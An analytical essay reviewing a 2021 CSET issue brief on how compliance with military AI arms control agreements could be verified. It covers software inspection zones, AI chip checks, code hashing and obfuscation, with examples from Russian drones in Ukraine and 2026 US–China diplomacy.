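# CSET's 2021 report "AI Verification": how compliance with military AI agreements might be checked

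## What the report set out to verify, and why it was thought impossible

Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* is a 28-page issue brief on arms control for artificial intelligence. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University, published it in February 2021. Mittelsteadt, then an AI policy fellow at Syracuse University's Institute for Security Policy and Law, wrote it for officials who oversee military AI or negotiate about it. He examined how an outsider could check whether states were keeping an agreement limiting what AI may do in a weapon.

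Arms control specialists call checking compliance with an agreement "verification", and states have gone about it in very different ways. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) describe the range in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. Under some treaties each state watches the others with its own means, while under others an international organization sends inspectors and runs monitoring equipment. Several agreements, such as the bans on "dumdum" bullets and on blinding lasers, have no compliance measures, but states regularly respect them.

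That record fits poorly with Mittelsteadt's premise that AI arms control will "languish" without verification. But armies lose rather little by giving up blinding lasers. Gubrud and Altmann say that how much checking a treaty needs depends partly on the military significance of the weapons, and they expect some autonomous weapons to be highly significant. Verification also matters for domestic politics, at least in the United States, where a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, recalls that verifiability was a major point of contention over the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected in 1999.

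Mittelsteadt adopts the United Nations' general definition of verification as collecting and analyzing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. He sets aside the computer science sense of the word, which is showing that software behaves as expected. "AI verification" means determining whether a country's AI, and the systems that use it, comply with a treaty. "AI verification mechanisms" are the tools that secure compliance by discouraging or detecting either a system's illicit use of AI or AI's illicit control over a system. Control matters most in practice. For example, a drone may legitimately use AI to navigate but still violate a treaty if the same AI can fire its missiles.

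### Is there AI in this machine, and what can it command?

Read literally, these definitions cover any treaty about any kind of AI. Mittelsteadt narrows the task to checking whether a mechanical system contains AI and which of the system's functions that AI could command. His standard example of such a system is a military drone. He calls some of these functions critical, meaning that regulators believe humans should control them, and admits that this definition is loose. His main example of a critical function is the decision to use force.

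This narrower scope suits two popular kinds of proposal: rules that keep a human in the loop whenever a weapon uses force, and bans on AI control of particular systems. It leaves out demonstrations that a system is safe and controllable, rules on how thoroughly developers must test, and the spread of norms. So a weapon could pass inspection and still be dangerous. The inspector would learn that a person gives the order to fire, but not whether the software that picked out the target works properly or whether the person had time to think.

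Gubrud and Altmann had already found the last of these problems in a US Defense Department directive, under which a human operator's "selection" of a target makes a weapon only semi-autonomous. They ask whether the operator must move a cursor over the target or can just say "Go" when only one group of targets is in view. They want a strict standard, under which a commander needs enough information to tell combatants from noncombatants without relying on the machine's assessment. Mittelsteadt leaves the choice of standard to regulators.

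AI also enters a weapon's life at two different stages. Training builds the model, and inference is the running of the finished model. Both involve large volumes of matrix multiplication, which a computer can split up and do in parallel. Ordinary central processors can do this work, though often slowly. AI chips do it faster, and they include graphics processors as well as circuits that manufacturers design for AI alone. For an inspector standing in front of a drone, inference is what counts, because the drone runs its model in the field and somebody trained that model earlier and elsewhere. (Later research on verification has paid much more attention to the data centers where training happens.)

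### Three obstacles and an assumption

Mittelsteadt gives three reasons why people tend to think inspections of military AI aren't worth attempting. One is complexity. Modern weapons already contain a lot of code, and machine learning makes it harder to understand, because training adjusts the algorithm in ways that need not make sense to a human. In his view, even the most talented engineers cannot decipher the result, let alone inspectors.

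AI also leaves no outward mark on the machine that runs it, and it has no standard list of ingredients. Inspectors therefore have nothing to look for that is comparable to enriched uranium in a nuclear inspection. Gubrud (2014) illustrates the problem with vehicles in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* If a vehicle has neither a cockpit nor a link to a remote operator, one may reasonably infer that it is meant to operate autonomously. But the presence of either proves very little, since the vehicle might be able to operate without it.

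The remaining obstacle is secrecy, because states and companies guard their algorithms closely and have good reason not to disclose even which of their systems contain AI.

Patient experts might make some headway with a complex system if they had the code and plenty of time, but states keep the code secret. Mittelsteadt argues that these difficulties become an impossibility when people assume that inspectors must treat a weapon as a monolith. If any unread portion of a drone's software could hide a program that controls the missiles, an inspector has to read all of it, and no state will allow that. He agrees that on this view verification "does indeed seem impossible", but he rejects the view because machines consist of subsystems. He proposes opening only the relevant ones, as "verification zones", and keeping the rest closed.

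### What Gubrud actually argued

Mittelsteadt attributes the view that inspectors need full access to "many experts" but cites only one article, Gubrud's of April 2014. It is an odd choice, because Gubrud was writing to stop the claim that a ban on autonomous weapons is unverifiable from becoming "a persistent canard". He posted the article, with Jürgen Altmann, on the website of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control while diplomats were discussing lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva. He reports as "a common remark" that verification would require inspecting software and that nations will never permit it. He does not dispute the remark, and adds that even clearly written code is hard to interpret and that an owner might obscure or encrypt it on purpose. He also grants that checking a ban on autonomous weapons "as such" may be impractical. He proposes instead that the treaty require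 states to keep each use of force under accountable human control, and that inspectors check that.

The 2013 working paper by Gubrud and Altmann sketches a way to check that a human operator ordered an attack. The operator's console records the video and data the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record. A device with a publicly available design, which they call a "glass box", stores the time of the command and a cryptographic hash of the record, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit. A second glass box on the weapon logs the moment of firing and receives the console's fingerprint over the communications link. Inspectors collect the fingerprints on periodic visits. If someone later disputes an attack, the state produces its record and the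 inspectors check that it matches the fingerprint. They also check that the command came before the shot and that the weapon was in contact with that console.

The scheme's main attraction is that it reveals no weapon software. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has changed the record since the console sealed it, but not that the scene in the video was genuine. Gubrud and Altmann also concede that tying a command to a particular person is difficult. When Altmann restated the proposal in 2024, he still said researchers need to systematically study the possibilities for cheating.

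The two camps therefore disagree less than the citation suggests. Mittelsteadt wants to verify what a weapon can do before it is used, while Gubrud and Altmann want to check afterwards what it did, because they consider verifying the absence of an autonomous option in software "virtually impossible" and too intrusive. They also warn that converting a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one might take only a software switch. Opening only a few subsystems to inspection makes verification less intrusive, but it is less useful against such a switch. It also can't prevent what Altmann further worries about, that a weapon's owner could quickly upload a different program after an inspection. Mittelsteadt proposes separate tools for detecting such changes.

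The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Altmann quotes, also judged arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but it recommended work on technical means to change that.

### How good the checking has to be

Mittelsteadt does not require these methods to be foolproof. He assumes that an actor with enough will and resources can find a way to deceive inspectors, which he calls spoofing. He uses a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who considered verification effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively", so that the violator gains nothing from cheating.

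This is a more forgiving test than perfect detection. Verification could miss a single drone with an illicit targeting program and still pass, because one drone hardly alters a military balance. A thousand drones might, and because software is easy to copy, the step from one to a thousand could be quick, leaving less time to respond. Gubrud and Altmann expect that militarily potent autonomous weapons will need extensive development and testing under fully autonomous control, on a scale that would be hard to conceal. If they are right, much of the warning would come from watching test ranges, with inspections of finished weapons as a supplement.

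Mittelsteadt adds a second, less demanding aim, discouragement. A mechanism that fails Nitze's test can still reduce harm if it leaves a would-be violator unsure how likely discovery is. The glass boxes depend heavily on this second aim. Altmann expects states to hand over their records only once the information has lost its value in combat, perhaps months after the attack, though probably not much more than a year. In a short war, that is too late to stop a violator from benefiting, but it would still give a government a reason to hesitate before cheating. Gubrud believes that the prospect of exposure would be enough to deter cheating, but this is true only where exposure would harm a government more than it hopes to gain on the battlefield.

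Mittelsteadt describes his proposals as "a list of possibilities, not answers", for engineers and diplomats to rework. In a footnote to his introduction, he refers readers to an Appendix A on the difficulties that have plagued AI verification, but the published PDF contains no such appendix. His case that earlier thinking went wrong therefore rests on the three obstacles and on his reading of Gubrud.

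### The promises of 2026

States have held expert discussions on lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. By Altmann's count in 2024, more than 100 states wanted a legally binding instrument and 10 opposed one, and the talks had produced only non-binding guidelines, from 2019. On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules, The Science Diplomat reported that month, but they did not settle whether the rules will be binding. Non-binding rules would give inspectors little to enforce. Altmann suggests that sealed records of attacks could still be useful before a treaty, as a confidence-building measure, if the parties trusted an intermediary to hold the fingerprints.

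In 2024, the United States and China affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, they agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these arrangements include no means of enforcement or verification and do not amount to arms control. Mittelsteadt does not name China or any other treaty partner, so asking how these two countries' compliance could be checked applies his work to a case he did not discuss.

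Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The fullest account is a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It refers to unnamed "other safeguards" and doesn't mention a published text or any way to check compliance.

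In the Chinese state news agency's report of Xi's meeting with Trump, which Guangming Online ran as Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain always under human control but did not mention military decisions. The two presidents also issued a joint declaration with Russia that day, published in full as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but does not mention AI. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Washington also does not seem eager for international regulation. On the day of the summit, Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

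The understanding is unclear even as a statement of principle. In the same interview, Bessent said both that humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An inspector would need to know which he meant. The first, broader promise covers individual drones, the kind of machine Mittelsteadt had in mind. The second, narrower one concerns orders from a headquarters, and an inspector could open every drone in the fleet without learning who or what had decided to send them.

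## Inspecting a weapon: open zones, checkpoints and chips

Mittelsteadt's inspection method relies on a drone being made up of subsystems, such as sensors, navigation, communications and firing. Each runs its own software, some of it AI and some conventional, and an operating system coordinates them. He compares the drone to an iPhone. Apple would be much more willing to show an inspector the flashlight app's code than the whole phone's, and the flashlight code might be enough if a treaty regulated only flashlights.

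Negotiators first agree on which subsystems carry out the critical functions. These become verification zones, and the state opens their code, hardware or both to inspectors. Everything else, including the operating system, can stay closed as a quarantine zone. In return, inspectors presume that every quarantine zone contains AI or is under AI control. They then look for AI in the verification zones and trace every command that can enter them back to its source. They can certify that a human controls a function if all commands come from open subsystems without AI, but not if any command could come from a quarantine zone.

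This presumption is the best idea in the scheme. Inspectors assume that secret code contains AI, so they don't have to find it there, and a state gains nothing by hiding it. They only need to know how the subsystems connect.

The simplest way to keep commands out of an open zone is an air gap, which means the zone has no physical connection to the closed ones. Where subsystems have to communicate, Mittelsteadt proposes a verification checkpoint, an interface through which every instruction to the open zone must pass. It authenticates each sender and blocks those without permission. He expects its code to be short and simple enough for an inspector to understand. His "centaur checkpoint" also filters instructions by type. For example, it could let a navigation AI send targeting coordinates to the weapons subsystem but block that AI's order to fire.

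### An armed drone as a graph

Mittelsteadt uses the example of a drone that must not use force without a human in the loop. The weapons subsystem is open, while subsystems such as fuel management stay closed. The table below adds a navigation AI and a centaur checkpoint to his example. Each row is an arrow in a graph from a possible sender to a receiver.

| Sender | Receiver | Compliant layout | Non-compliant layout |
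|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's console (open) | Checkpoint (open) | Coordinates and "fire" | Coordinates and "fire" |
| Navigation AI (closed) | Checkpoint (open) | Coordinates only | Coordinates only |
| Checkpoint (open) | Weapons subsystem (open) | Whatever the checkpoint accepts | Whatever the checkpoint accepts |
| Navigation AI (closed) | Weapons subsystem (open) | No connection | Shared data cable that can carry "fire" |
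| Fuel management (closed) | Weapons subsystem (open) | No connection | No connection |

To judge a layout, an inspector keeps only the arrows that can carry a "fire" command and checks whether any path along them leads from a closed subsystem to the weapons. The compliant layout has no such path, but the other does because the shared cable bypasses the checkpoint.

The checkpoint is identical in both drones and works perfectly, so an inspector who read only its code would pass them both. Inspectors therefore also need to see every way into the weapons subsystem, including its cables, any memory it shares with other programs and the ports that technicians use for maintenance. That is far less to inspect than all of a drone's software, but more than the single convenient point of inspection that Mittelsteadt describes.

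### Can an open zone run under a closed operating system?

Inspectors can see a cable between subsystems, but many subsystems are programs that share one computer. The operating system keeps these programs apart, allocates their memory and delivers their messages. It can usually also change a program's memory or deliver a "fire" message under a false sender's name. Mittelsteadt thinks states are unlikely to let anyone inspect the operating system, so he accepts it as a "black box" and places it in quarantine. This conflicts with his decision to let designers mark off verification zones by software alone. By his own rule, a zone that runs under a closed operating system fails, because inspectors must presume that AI controls the operating system that separates the zone from everything else.

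An engineer could get around this by giving the weapons subsystem its own computer with an open operating system, or by running the secret software on top of a small core that anyone may read. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded trials that combined elements of both in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. Mittelsteadt does not cite HACMS, which was meant to keep hackers out and had nothing to do with treaties, but it is good evidence on whether engineers can separate subsystems in a real aircraft.

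*A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, describes the work on a modified commercial quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Each aircraft had a flight computer to control the flying and a mission computer to communicate with the ground and run the camera. The engineers put seL4 on the mission computers. It is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, stripped down to the essentials. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein and colleagues (2018), seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification. Further proofs establish that no program running on seL4 can gain more authority than the system's access policy gives it, or change data that the policy bars it from changing.

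On the quadcopter, the camera software ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own copy of Linux. The engineers assumed that an attacker already controlled it. The only route from the outside world to the flight computer was through a small cryptography component, which forwarded a command only if it carried the ground station's authentication. In Mittelsteadt's terms, this component was a checkpoint. Such a component also helps when a drone's radio is secret. In the HACMS design, the radio software received only encrypted messages, so it could corrupt a command but not forge one. The trace can therefore still work with a closed radio if an open component behind it authenticates the commands.

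In 2013, professional penetration testers gained enough control of the original helicopter to crash it or send it anywhere. According to DARPA's case study *HACMS*, the same kind of team later spent six weeks attacking the rebuilt version and failed. The testers, who had all the code and documentation, were then given access to the camera's partition and could not get out of it. In February 2017, the helicopter flew while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the aircraft still operated safely.

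The centaur checkpoint also has a precedent. The helicopter used a NATO protocol that assigns different levels of authority to different commands, so a ground station allowed to move the camera may not be allowed to set a new course. Cofer and colleagues modeled the helicopter's version of these rules and verified it with a proof tool. More recently, Collins Aerospace (2025) tested a setup close to what a quarantined AI would need, running drone autonomy software in a virtual machine on seL4. The laboratory test simulated the flight and exposed only one interface.

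However, HACMS does not show that inspectors could accept a black box. The helicopter's flight computer kept a commercial operating system without a correctness proof, and the engineers accepted this because the mission computer shielded it from outside attackers. In an arms inspection the closed computer is itself under suspicion, so the barrier would have to separate it from the weapons. Klein and colleagues write that their whole argument "hinges on" the running software enforcing the boundaries in the design. Unlike DARPA's engineers, a state that planned to cheat would want a gap in those boundaries. The proofs also depend on assumptions about how the hardware behaves, and the inspected state supplies the hardware. Both sides could at least examine an open kernel like seL4 in advance, but inspectors would still need to confirm that the drone was running an unmodified copy.

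### Who sends the command, and who chose the target

Suppose inspectors trace the "fire" command to the radio and find that the drone accepts it only with a valid cryptographic key. They would know that the sender had the key, but not that the sender was a person, since a program at the ground station could use the same key. HACMS did not try to solve this problem. Its engineers assumed that an authorized user may give any command, even one that destroys the aircraft, and they saw no straightforward remedy if someone else took over that user's identity.

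The console on the ground therefore has to be an open zone too, which Mittelsteadt's drone example leaves out. Inspecting one console might not be enough, because the protocol on the Little Bird lets any compliant ground station control any compliant aircraft, and clearing one station would tell an inspector little about the others. The drone would have to accept keys only from consoles that inspectors had examined, and even then someone could connect a machine that presses the button. The recording console that Gubrud and Altmann proposed, which films the operator's hands, addresses this gap better than any inspection of the drone.

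A human "fire" command doesn't prove that a human exercised judgment. The centaur checkpoint allows an AI to supply the coordinates, so the AI may in effect have chosen the target. A stricter checkpoint could require the operator's own message to include the coordinates. This would stop software from switching targets after the decision, but it could not show that the operator had thought about the coordinates.

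In the war in Ukraine the roles are often reversed, with a human choosing the target and a machine carrying out the attack. According to Euromaidan Press' *A $50 computer just flew Russia’s newest jet drone*, an operator of the Geran-4, a Russian jet drone, picks a ship and locks the drone onto it. A small onboard computer then flies the attack, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that the developers of another Russian drone, the Tyuvik, describe a similar arrangement. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own.

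These weapons are a harder case for Mittelsteadt's method than his own example. Designers can separate the weapons subsystem from navigation in a drone that carries missiles, but not in one that attacks by crashing into its target, because it uses force by steering. Letting an AI navigate but not fire therefore makes little sense in the last seconds of such a drone's flight. Manufacturers are also merging the parts that inspectors would want to separate. iHLS describes a 100-gram autopilot that combines visual target tracking and flight control in one unit with a quad-core processor.

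Inspection would occasionally be easy. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes a drone that hit a Ukrainian facility and contained only a camera and a computer, with no visible control antenna. If it had no radio, no human could have commanded it after launch, though someone may have chosen its target beforehand.

### Looking for AI chips

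A state that will not show any software could let inspectors open a subsystem and check its hardware for AI chips. If the weapons subsystem has no AI chips and no connection to a subsystem that might have them, it is probably not under AI control. Mittelsteadt considers this less intrusive than reading code, because an inspector can't work out a chip's design by looking at it. He therefore thinks states might let inspectors check an entire weapon. Such an inspection would suit a treaty that bans AI from a system altogether.

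He lists four features that make AI chips good at their job:

- They do many calculations in parallel, where a central processor does more of them in sequence.
- They use numbers with fewer digits after the decimal point, which makes each calculation faster.
- They often place memory physically closer to the processor, so that data arrive sooner.
- They have many circuits that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, the basic step of matrix multiplication.

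None of this is visible from outside the chip's casing. Ukrainian investigators have had to rely on labels. In August 2026, ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* reported that the missile contained a Jetson, a small computer that Nvidia builds around a graphics processor for robots and other machines. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* gives the chip marking that corresponds to the module. A state expecting inspectors could grind off such a marking or print a different one. Mittelsteadt leaves engineers to decide which qualities should identify an AI chip.

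Mittelsteadt supports the method with a forecast. Citing McKinsey, he writes that within five years 70 percent of the chips in AI systems would be application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which he describes as exclusively for AI. Most AI systems would then be recognizable by their chips. The forecast in the 2019 McKinsey article he cites, *Artificial-intelligence hardware*, is narrower. McKinsey expected ASICs to have about 70 percent of the market for inference "at the edge", meaning on devices such as self-driving cars, by 2025. For inference in data centers it expected 40 percent, with ordinary central processors still at 50 percent. Drones are edge devices, so the 70 percent figure is relevant to them, but Mittelsteadt applied it to all AI systems. McKinsey also expected the ASICs that train AI on edge devices to come "built into systems on chips", which combine several kinds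 of circuit in one component, so an inspector would not find a separate AI chip.

Market shares are weak evidence of what weapon designers choose, and the drones found in Ukraine do not fit the forecast well. A Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist board with an ordinary processor, steers the Geran-4 into a ship. Its software does "machine vision", which may or may not use machine learning, but such boards can run AI. *Veg Delivers GPS-Free Autonomous Drone Navigation with SLAM* describes a quadcopter that detects objects with a neural network and runs entirely on a Raspberry Pi 4 and an even simpler board. Sanctions on a particular brand would not help inspectors much either, because several Chinese companies make boards with comparable computing power, according to heise online's *Russian jet kamikaze drone with Raspberry Pi 4*.

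Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a more worrying example, a Russian drone that carries an Orange Pi 5, another small general-purpose computer. The drone's machine-vision system can order the charge to detonate. The computer's main chip, a Rockchip RK3588, has eight ordinary processor cores and a block of AI circuits on the same piece of silicon. An inspector checking against a list of dedicated AI chips would clear the board, even though it can trigger detonation, the kind of function that a treaty would reserve for humans.

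Mittelsteadt warned that central processors might be enough for small drones, so finding no AI chip would prove little. He expected large or expensive systems to need AI chips for speed, and added that a system too slow without them might be of little concern. But the Geran-4, a jet drone 3.5 meters long, uses a computer that costs about $50. The computer only follows a target that a human has already marked, which is evidently enough to hit a ship.

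Inspectors would also raise false alarms. Another Russian drone, the V2U, carries a Jetson, and Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that it probably navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the terrain. A human can also control it remotely through a mobile phone network. AI navigation could be legal under a treaty that restricts AI only in the decision to use force. Widening the search to include boards like the Raspberry Pi would catch more violations but also flag far more innocent electronics. Litnarovych's *British Raspberry Pi Found Powering Russia’s Geran Strike Drone Despite Santions* describes one in the Geran-2's upgraded telemetry and onboard electronics. Since Mittelsteadt counts graphics processors as AI chips, even a chip that draws images on a screen could raise suspicion.

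"AI Verification" calls chip inspection "blunt" and recommends it as a "first pass" to decide which systems need closer scrutiny. That seems right when inspectors find a chip. But finding no chip deserves much less weight than it did in 2021, and inspectors who skipped the software check for that reason would miss some of the weapons now in use.

### The price of openness, and the chemical weapons precedent

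Mittelsteadt admits that current weapons don't suit his method well. Their subsystems are often too interconnected to divide, so he expects the changes to come gradually, as states develop new systems. HACMS suggests that some existing aircraft could change sooner. Boeing's engineers did most of the work of rebuilding the software. They first moved the mission computer's old software into a virtual machine on seL4, then split it across several virtual machines, and finally rewrote the most important parts.

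In June 2025 the US Air Force agreed to use related tools on the MQ-9 Reaper, a much larger armed drone. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) describes such projects as lasting about two years. They are meant to make software more secure and testing faster, and the plan does not involve foreign inspectors.

Mittelsteadt also worries that checkpoints will slow a weapon down. The Little Bird's test pilots noticed no difference, but Klein and colleagues say that dividing a system into more parts increases the overhead of communication between them.

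Cybersecurity is a harder problem, because a state reveals to potential attackers whatever it shows inspectors. The HACMS testers had full documentation and still failed, so a well-separated system can stay secure even when much about it is disclosed. But few existing drones are likely to be so well built. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the difficulty is general, because each added measure of assurance may expose valuable information, and limiting the exposure leaves uncertainty. Mittelsteadt hopes that states will keep their most secret technology out of the open zones and seek their advantage elsewhere. He also wants them to do the engineering research together to build trust.

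He takes encouragement from the Chemical Weapons Convention. He writes that the United States signed it in 1997 and was still making the changes it required, with a goal of finishing by 2023. The signature date is wrong. The United States signed the convention on January 13, 1993, according to an earlier page from the Arms Control Association, and ratified it on April 25, 1997, according to the association's *The Final Push for U.S. Chemical Weapons Demilitarization* (2022). The convention entered into force on April 29, 1997.

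The United States met his 2023 goal. It had missed deadlines in 2007 and 2012, but it destroyed its last declared chemical munition on July 7, 2023, more than two months before the final deadline. The OPCW (2023), the organization that implements the convention, confirmed that all stockpiles its members had declared had been destroyed.

The US destruction of its chemical weapons shows that a state may spend decades, and in this case more than $40 billion, carrying out an arms control agreement. It is a weaker guide to redesigning drones. The delays came largely from disputes over how to destroy the chemicals safely, and the Pentagon called the stockpile "obsolete", whereas Mittelsteadt is asking states to rebuild weapons they still want to use. Destroying a shell is also irreversible, while a state can change a drone's software after the inspectors leave.

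The convention has not ended suspicions that states are hiding weapons, either. The OPCW and many countries have accused Russia and Syria of keeping secret stocks (Rozei, 2023, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*). Mittelsteadt's inspectors would have a similar problem with any undeclared drones.

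## Detecting changes after the inspectors leave

Altmann warned that a drone's owner could quickly load different software once the inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that updating software is far quicker than building another missile or enrichment plant. Mittelsteadt accepts that inspections give certainty only "in the very short term", so he adds tools for "sustained verification", or checking that a system stays compliant between inspections. The three he discusses are hashing, obfuscation and monitoring electromagnetic emissions.

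The report takes hashing and obfuscation from what the Pentagon calls anti-tamper technology, which is meant to make tampering so slow and expensive that the owner will have replaced the equipment before anyone succeeds. But the Pentagon wants to protect equipment from outsiders, while in arms control the suspected tamperer is the owner, who has the source code, the hardware and plenty of time.

### Fingerprints of code

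The cryptographic hashes that Gubrud and Altmann wanted for records of attacks can also seal a drone's code. Mittelsteadt's example of a hash is the King James text of Genesis, 39,808 words long, which the widely used function SHA-256 reduces to 64 characters. He lists five properties that such a function needs:

- The same input always gives the same hash.
- A computer can calculate the hash quickly.
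- Nobody can easily work back from the hash to the input.
- In practice, no two inputs give the same hash.
- A small change to the input changes the hash drastically (the "avalanche effect").

At the end of an inspection, the inspector hashes the code of a verification zone, or of the whole drone, and keeps the result. On a later visit the inspector hashes the code again, and if the results differ, the code has been changed. A state can allow this even for software it refuses to show, because the hash does not reveal the code. The protection is weaker if the inspector can guess what the code is. For example, an inspector who suspects that a drone runs one of a dozen published autopilots can hash all twelve and compare. The state could prevent this by mixing a secret random number into the code before hashing it.

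Mittelsteadt also imagines a "hashing device" on the drone that would occasionally hash the code and broadcast the result to an observer. He concedes that this would be somewhat invasive. It would also be awkward in combat, because transmissions help an enemy find the drone. The device could store the hashes until the drone landed, but that would delay any warning of a change.

The main concern "AI Verification" raises about hashing is that a state might alter its code and still produce the same hash. Once inspectors have recorded a program's SHA-256 hash, finding a different program with that hash takes about 2^256 attempts, because there are 2^256 possible outputs. Before then, the state could look for any two programs with the same hash, which takes only about 2^128 attempts because each new program could match any of the earlier ones.

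The smaller number matters because the inspected state writes the code. In principle, it could prepare two programs with the same hash, show inspectors one and install the other afterwards. But even at a billion trillion attempts per second, finding such a pair would take about 11 billion years. Mittelsteadt's estimate of "perhaps decades" is far too low, unless someone finds a flaw in the hash function. Inspectors could also add a random number before hashing, which would make a pair prepared in advance useless.

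Hash functions do sometimes turn out to have flaws. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function that the US standards institute NIST had once endorsed. They chose both files themselves, and their attack gave no way to match a file that someone else had chosen. Mittelsteadt cites Bitcoin, which relies on SHA-256, as evidence that the best functions are robust, since anyone who cracked it could make a fortune. This is less relevant than it looks, because Bitcoin miners search for inputs whose hash falls below a set value, and finding two programs with the same hash would not help them do that.

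### Does the cryptography news of December 2026 matter?

AI has made flaws in cryptography easier to find. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes attacks on the digital signature scheme HAWK and on a shortened version of the cipher AES. The company's researchers found these attacks with an AI model in 2026. Neither target is a hash function, and the attacks do not affect any system in use.

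On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that both companies had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" (Anthropic, 2026). The statement names no algorithm and does not mention hash functions. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the US government has not identified the affected standards either, or said whether the findings weaken them or break them completely. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) infers from official advice that the likely problem is 256-bit elliptic curves, which computers use to agree on keys and sign messages.

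There is no public evidence that the findings affect SHA-256, and some indirect evidence that they don't. The companies say NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected, and one of these, SLH-DSA, builds its signatures from hash functions such as SHA-256. But its designers avoided relying on the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash, so the companies' statement is better evidence that it is still hard to find an input matching a given hash than that it is still hard to find such a pair.

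The news could still matter for the broadcasting device. Observers need a digital signature to confirm that a broadcast came from the device, and someone might be able to forge a signature that relies on a weakened curve. Designers could instead use ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard that Valsorda considers sound.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows only that the code has not changed since the inspection. If a closed zone already contained an illegal targeting program then, its hash would still match years later.

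An inspector can learn little from a changed hash. Because of the avalanche effect, a corrected typing error and a new AI that controls missiles both produce a completely different string, and the inspector has to read the code to tell which change was made. The state won't allow this in closed zones. But Mittelsteadt's inspectors already presume that closed zones contain AI, so they have little reason to care about changes there. It would make more sense to hash only the open zones and their checkpoints.

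Some violations might not change the code. If a program already contains an autonomous mode, an operator may only need to change a setting to turn it on, which is the kind of software switch Gubrud and Altmann warn about. Inspectors would have to include settings in the hash and decide which ones may legitimately change between missions.

A hash of stored code also doesn't prove that the drone is running that code. Engineers address this with remote attestation, which *EMMA* (Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues, 2019) describes for small embedded computers. A trusted verifier sends the device a challenge. The device computes a response, typically from a checksum of its own program, and the verifier compares it with the response an unaltered device would give. The challenge is new each time, so the device can't reuse an old response. But the verifier has to check more than the response, because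 a correct response means little if someone has altered the program that calculates it.

Many larger processors have protected hardware for detecting software changes, which measures the software and signs the result with a secret key. As of 2026, this protects reasonably well against a remote hacker, but much less well against someone who owns the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used physical access to a server to extract an Intel processor's attestation keys and forge its reports. Chipmakers generally exclude such physical attacks from what these features promise to stop. An arms inspector can't exclude them, because the suspected state keeps the drone in its own hangar and may have made the chips.

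### Obfuscation and SafeWare

Obfuscation scrambles a program so that it works as before but people cannot understand it. Inspectors could keep a copy of the scrambled code and compare it with what they find on later visits. Mittelsteadt sees a possible advantage over hashing, because inspectors would compare the code itself and need not worry about two programs sharing a hash. The gain is tiny with SHA-256, since two programs are extremely unlikely to share a SHA-256 hash.

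"AI Verification" correctly judges obfuscation "in its current state" to be probably less secure than hashing. Obfuscated code still reveals some of its structure, and anyone who has it can run it to learn what it does. An attacker may also find vulnerabilities in it without understanding its purpose. The report cites DARPA's estimate that the best existing techniques took only about a day's work to crack.

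Mittelsteadt hoped for more from SafeWare, a DARPA program that he calls a "moonshot". He writes that its software would be "probably secure", which must be a slip for "provably", since the program's goal was obfuscation with mathematical proofs of security. Its best-known legacy is a theoretical result from August 2020, six months before "AI Verification" came out. With partial funding from SafeWare, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build "indistinguishability obfuscation" from well-studied mathematical assumptions. This method guarantees that if two programs of the same size do the same thing, nobody can feasibly tell which one a scrambled version came from.

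Their obfuscation construction was far too slow for real software, let alone a drone in flight. One of its assumptions also concerns elliptic curves, though not the ones Valsorda suspects. Even a fast version would pose a problem for arms control, because an inspector wants to know whether a program contains AI, and good obfuscation would help a state hide it.

### Monitoring a processor's emissions

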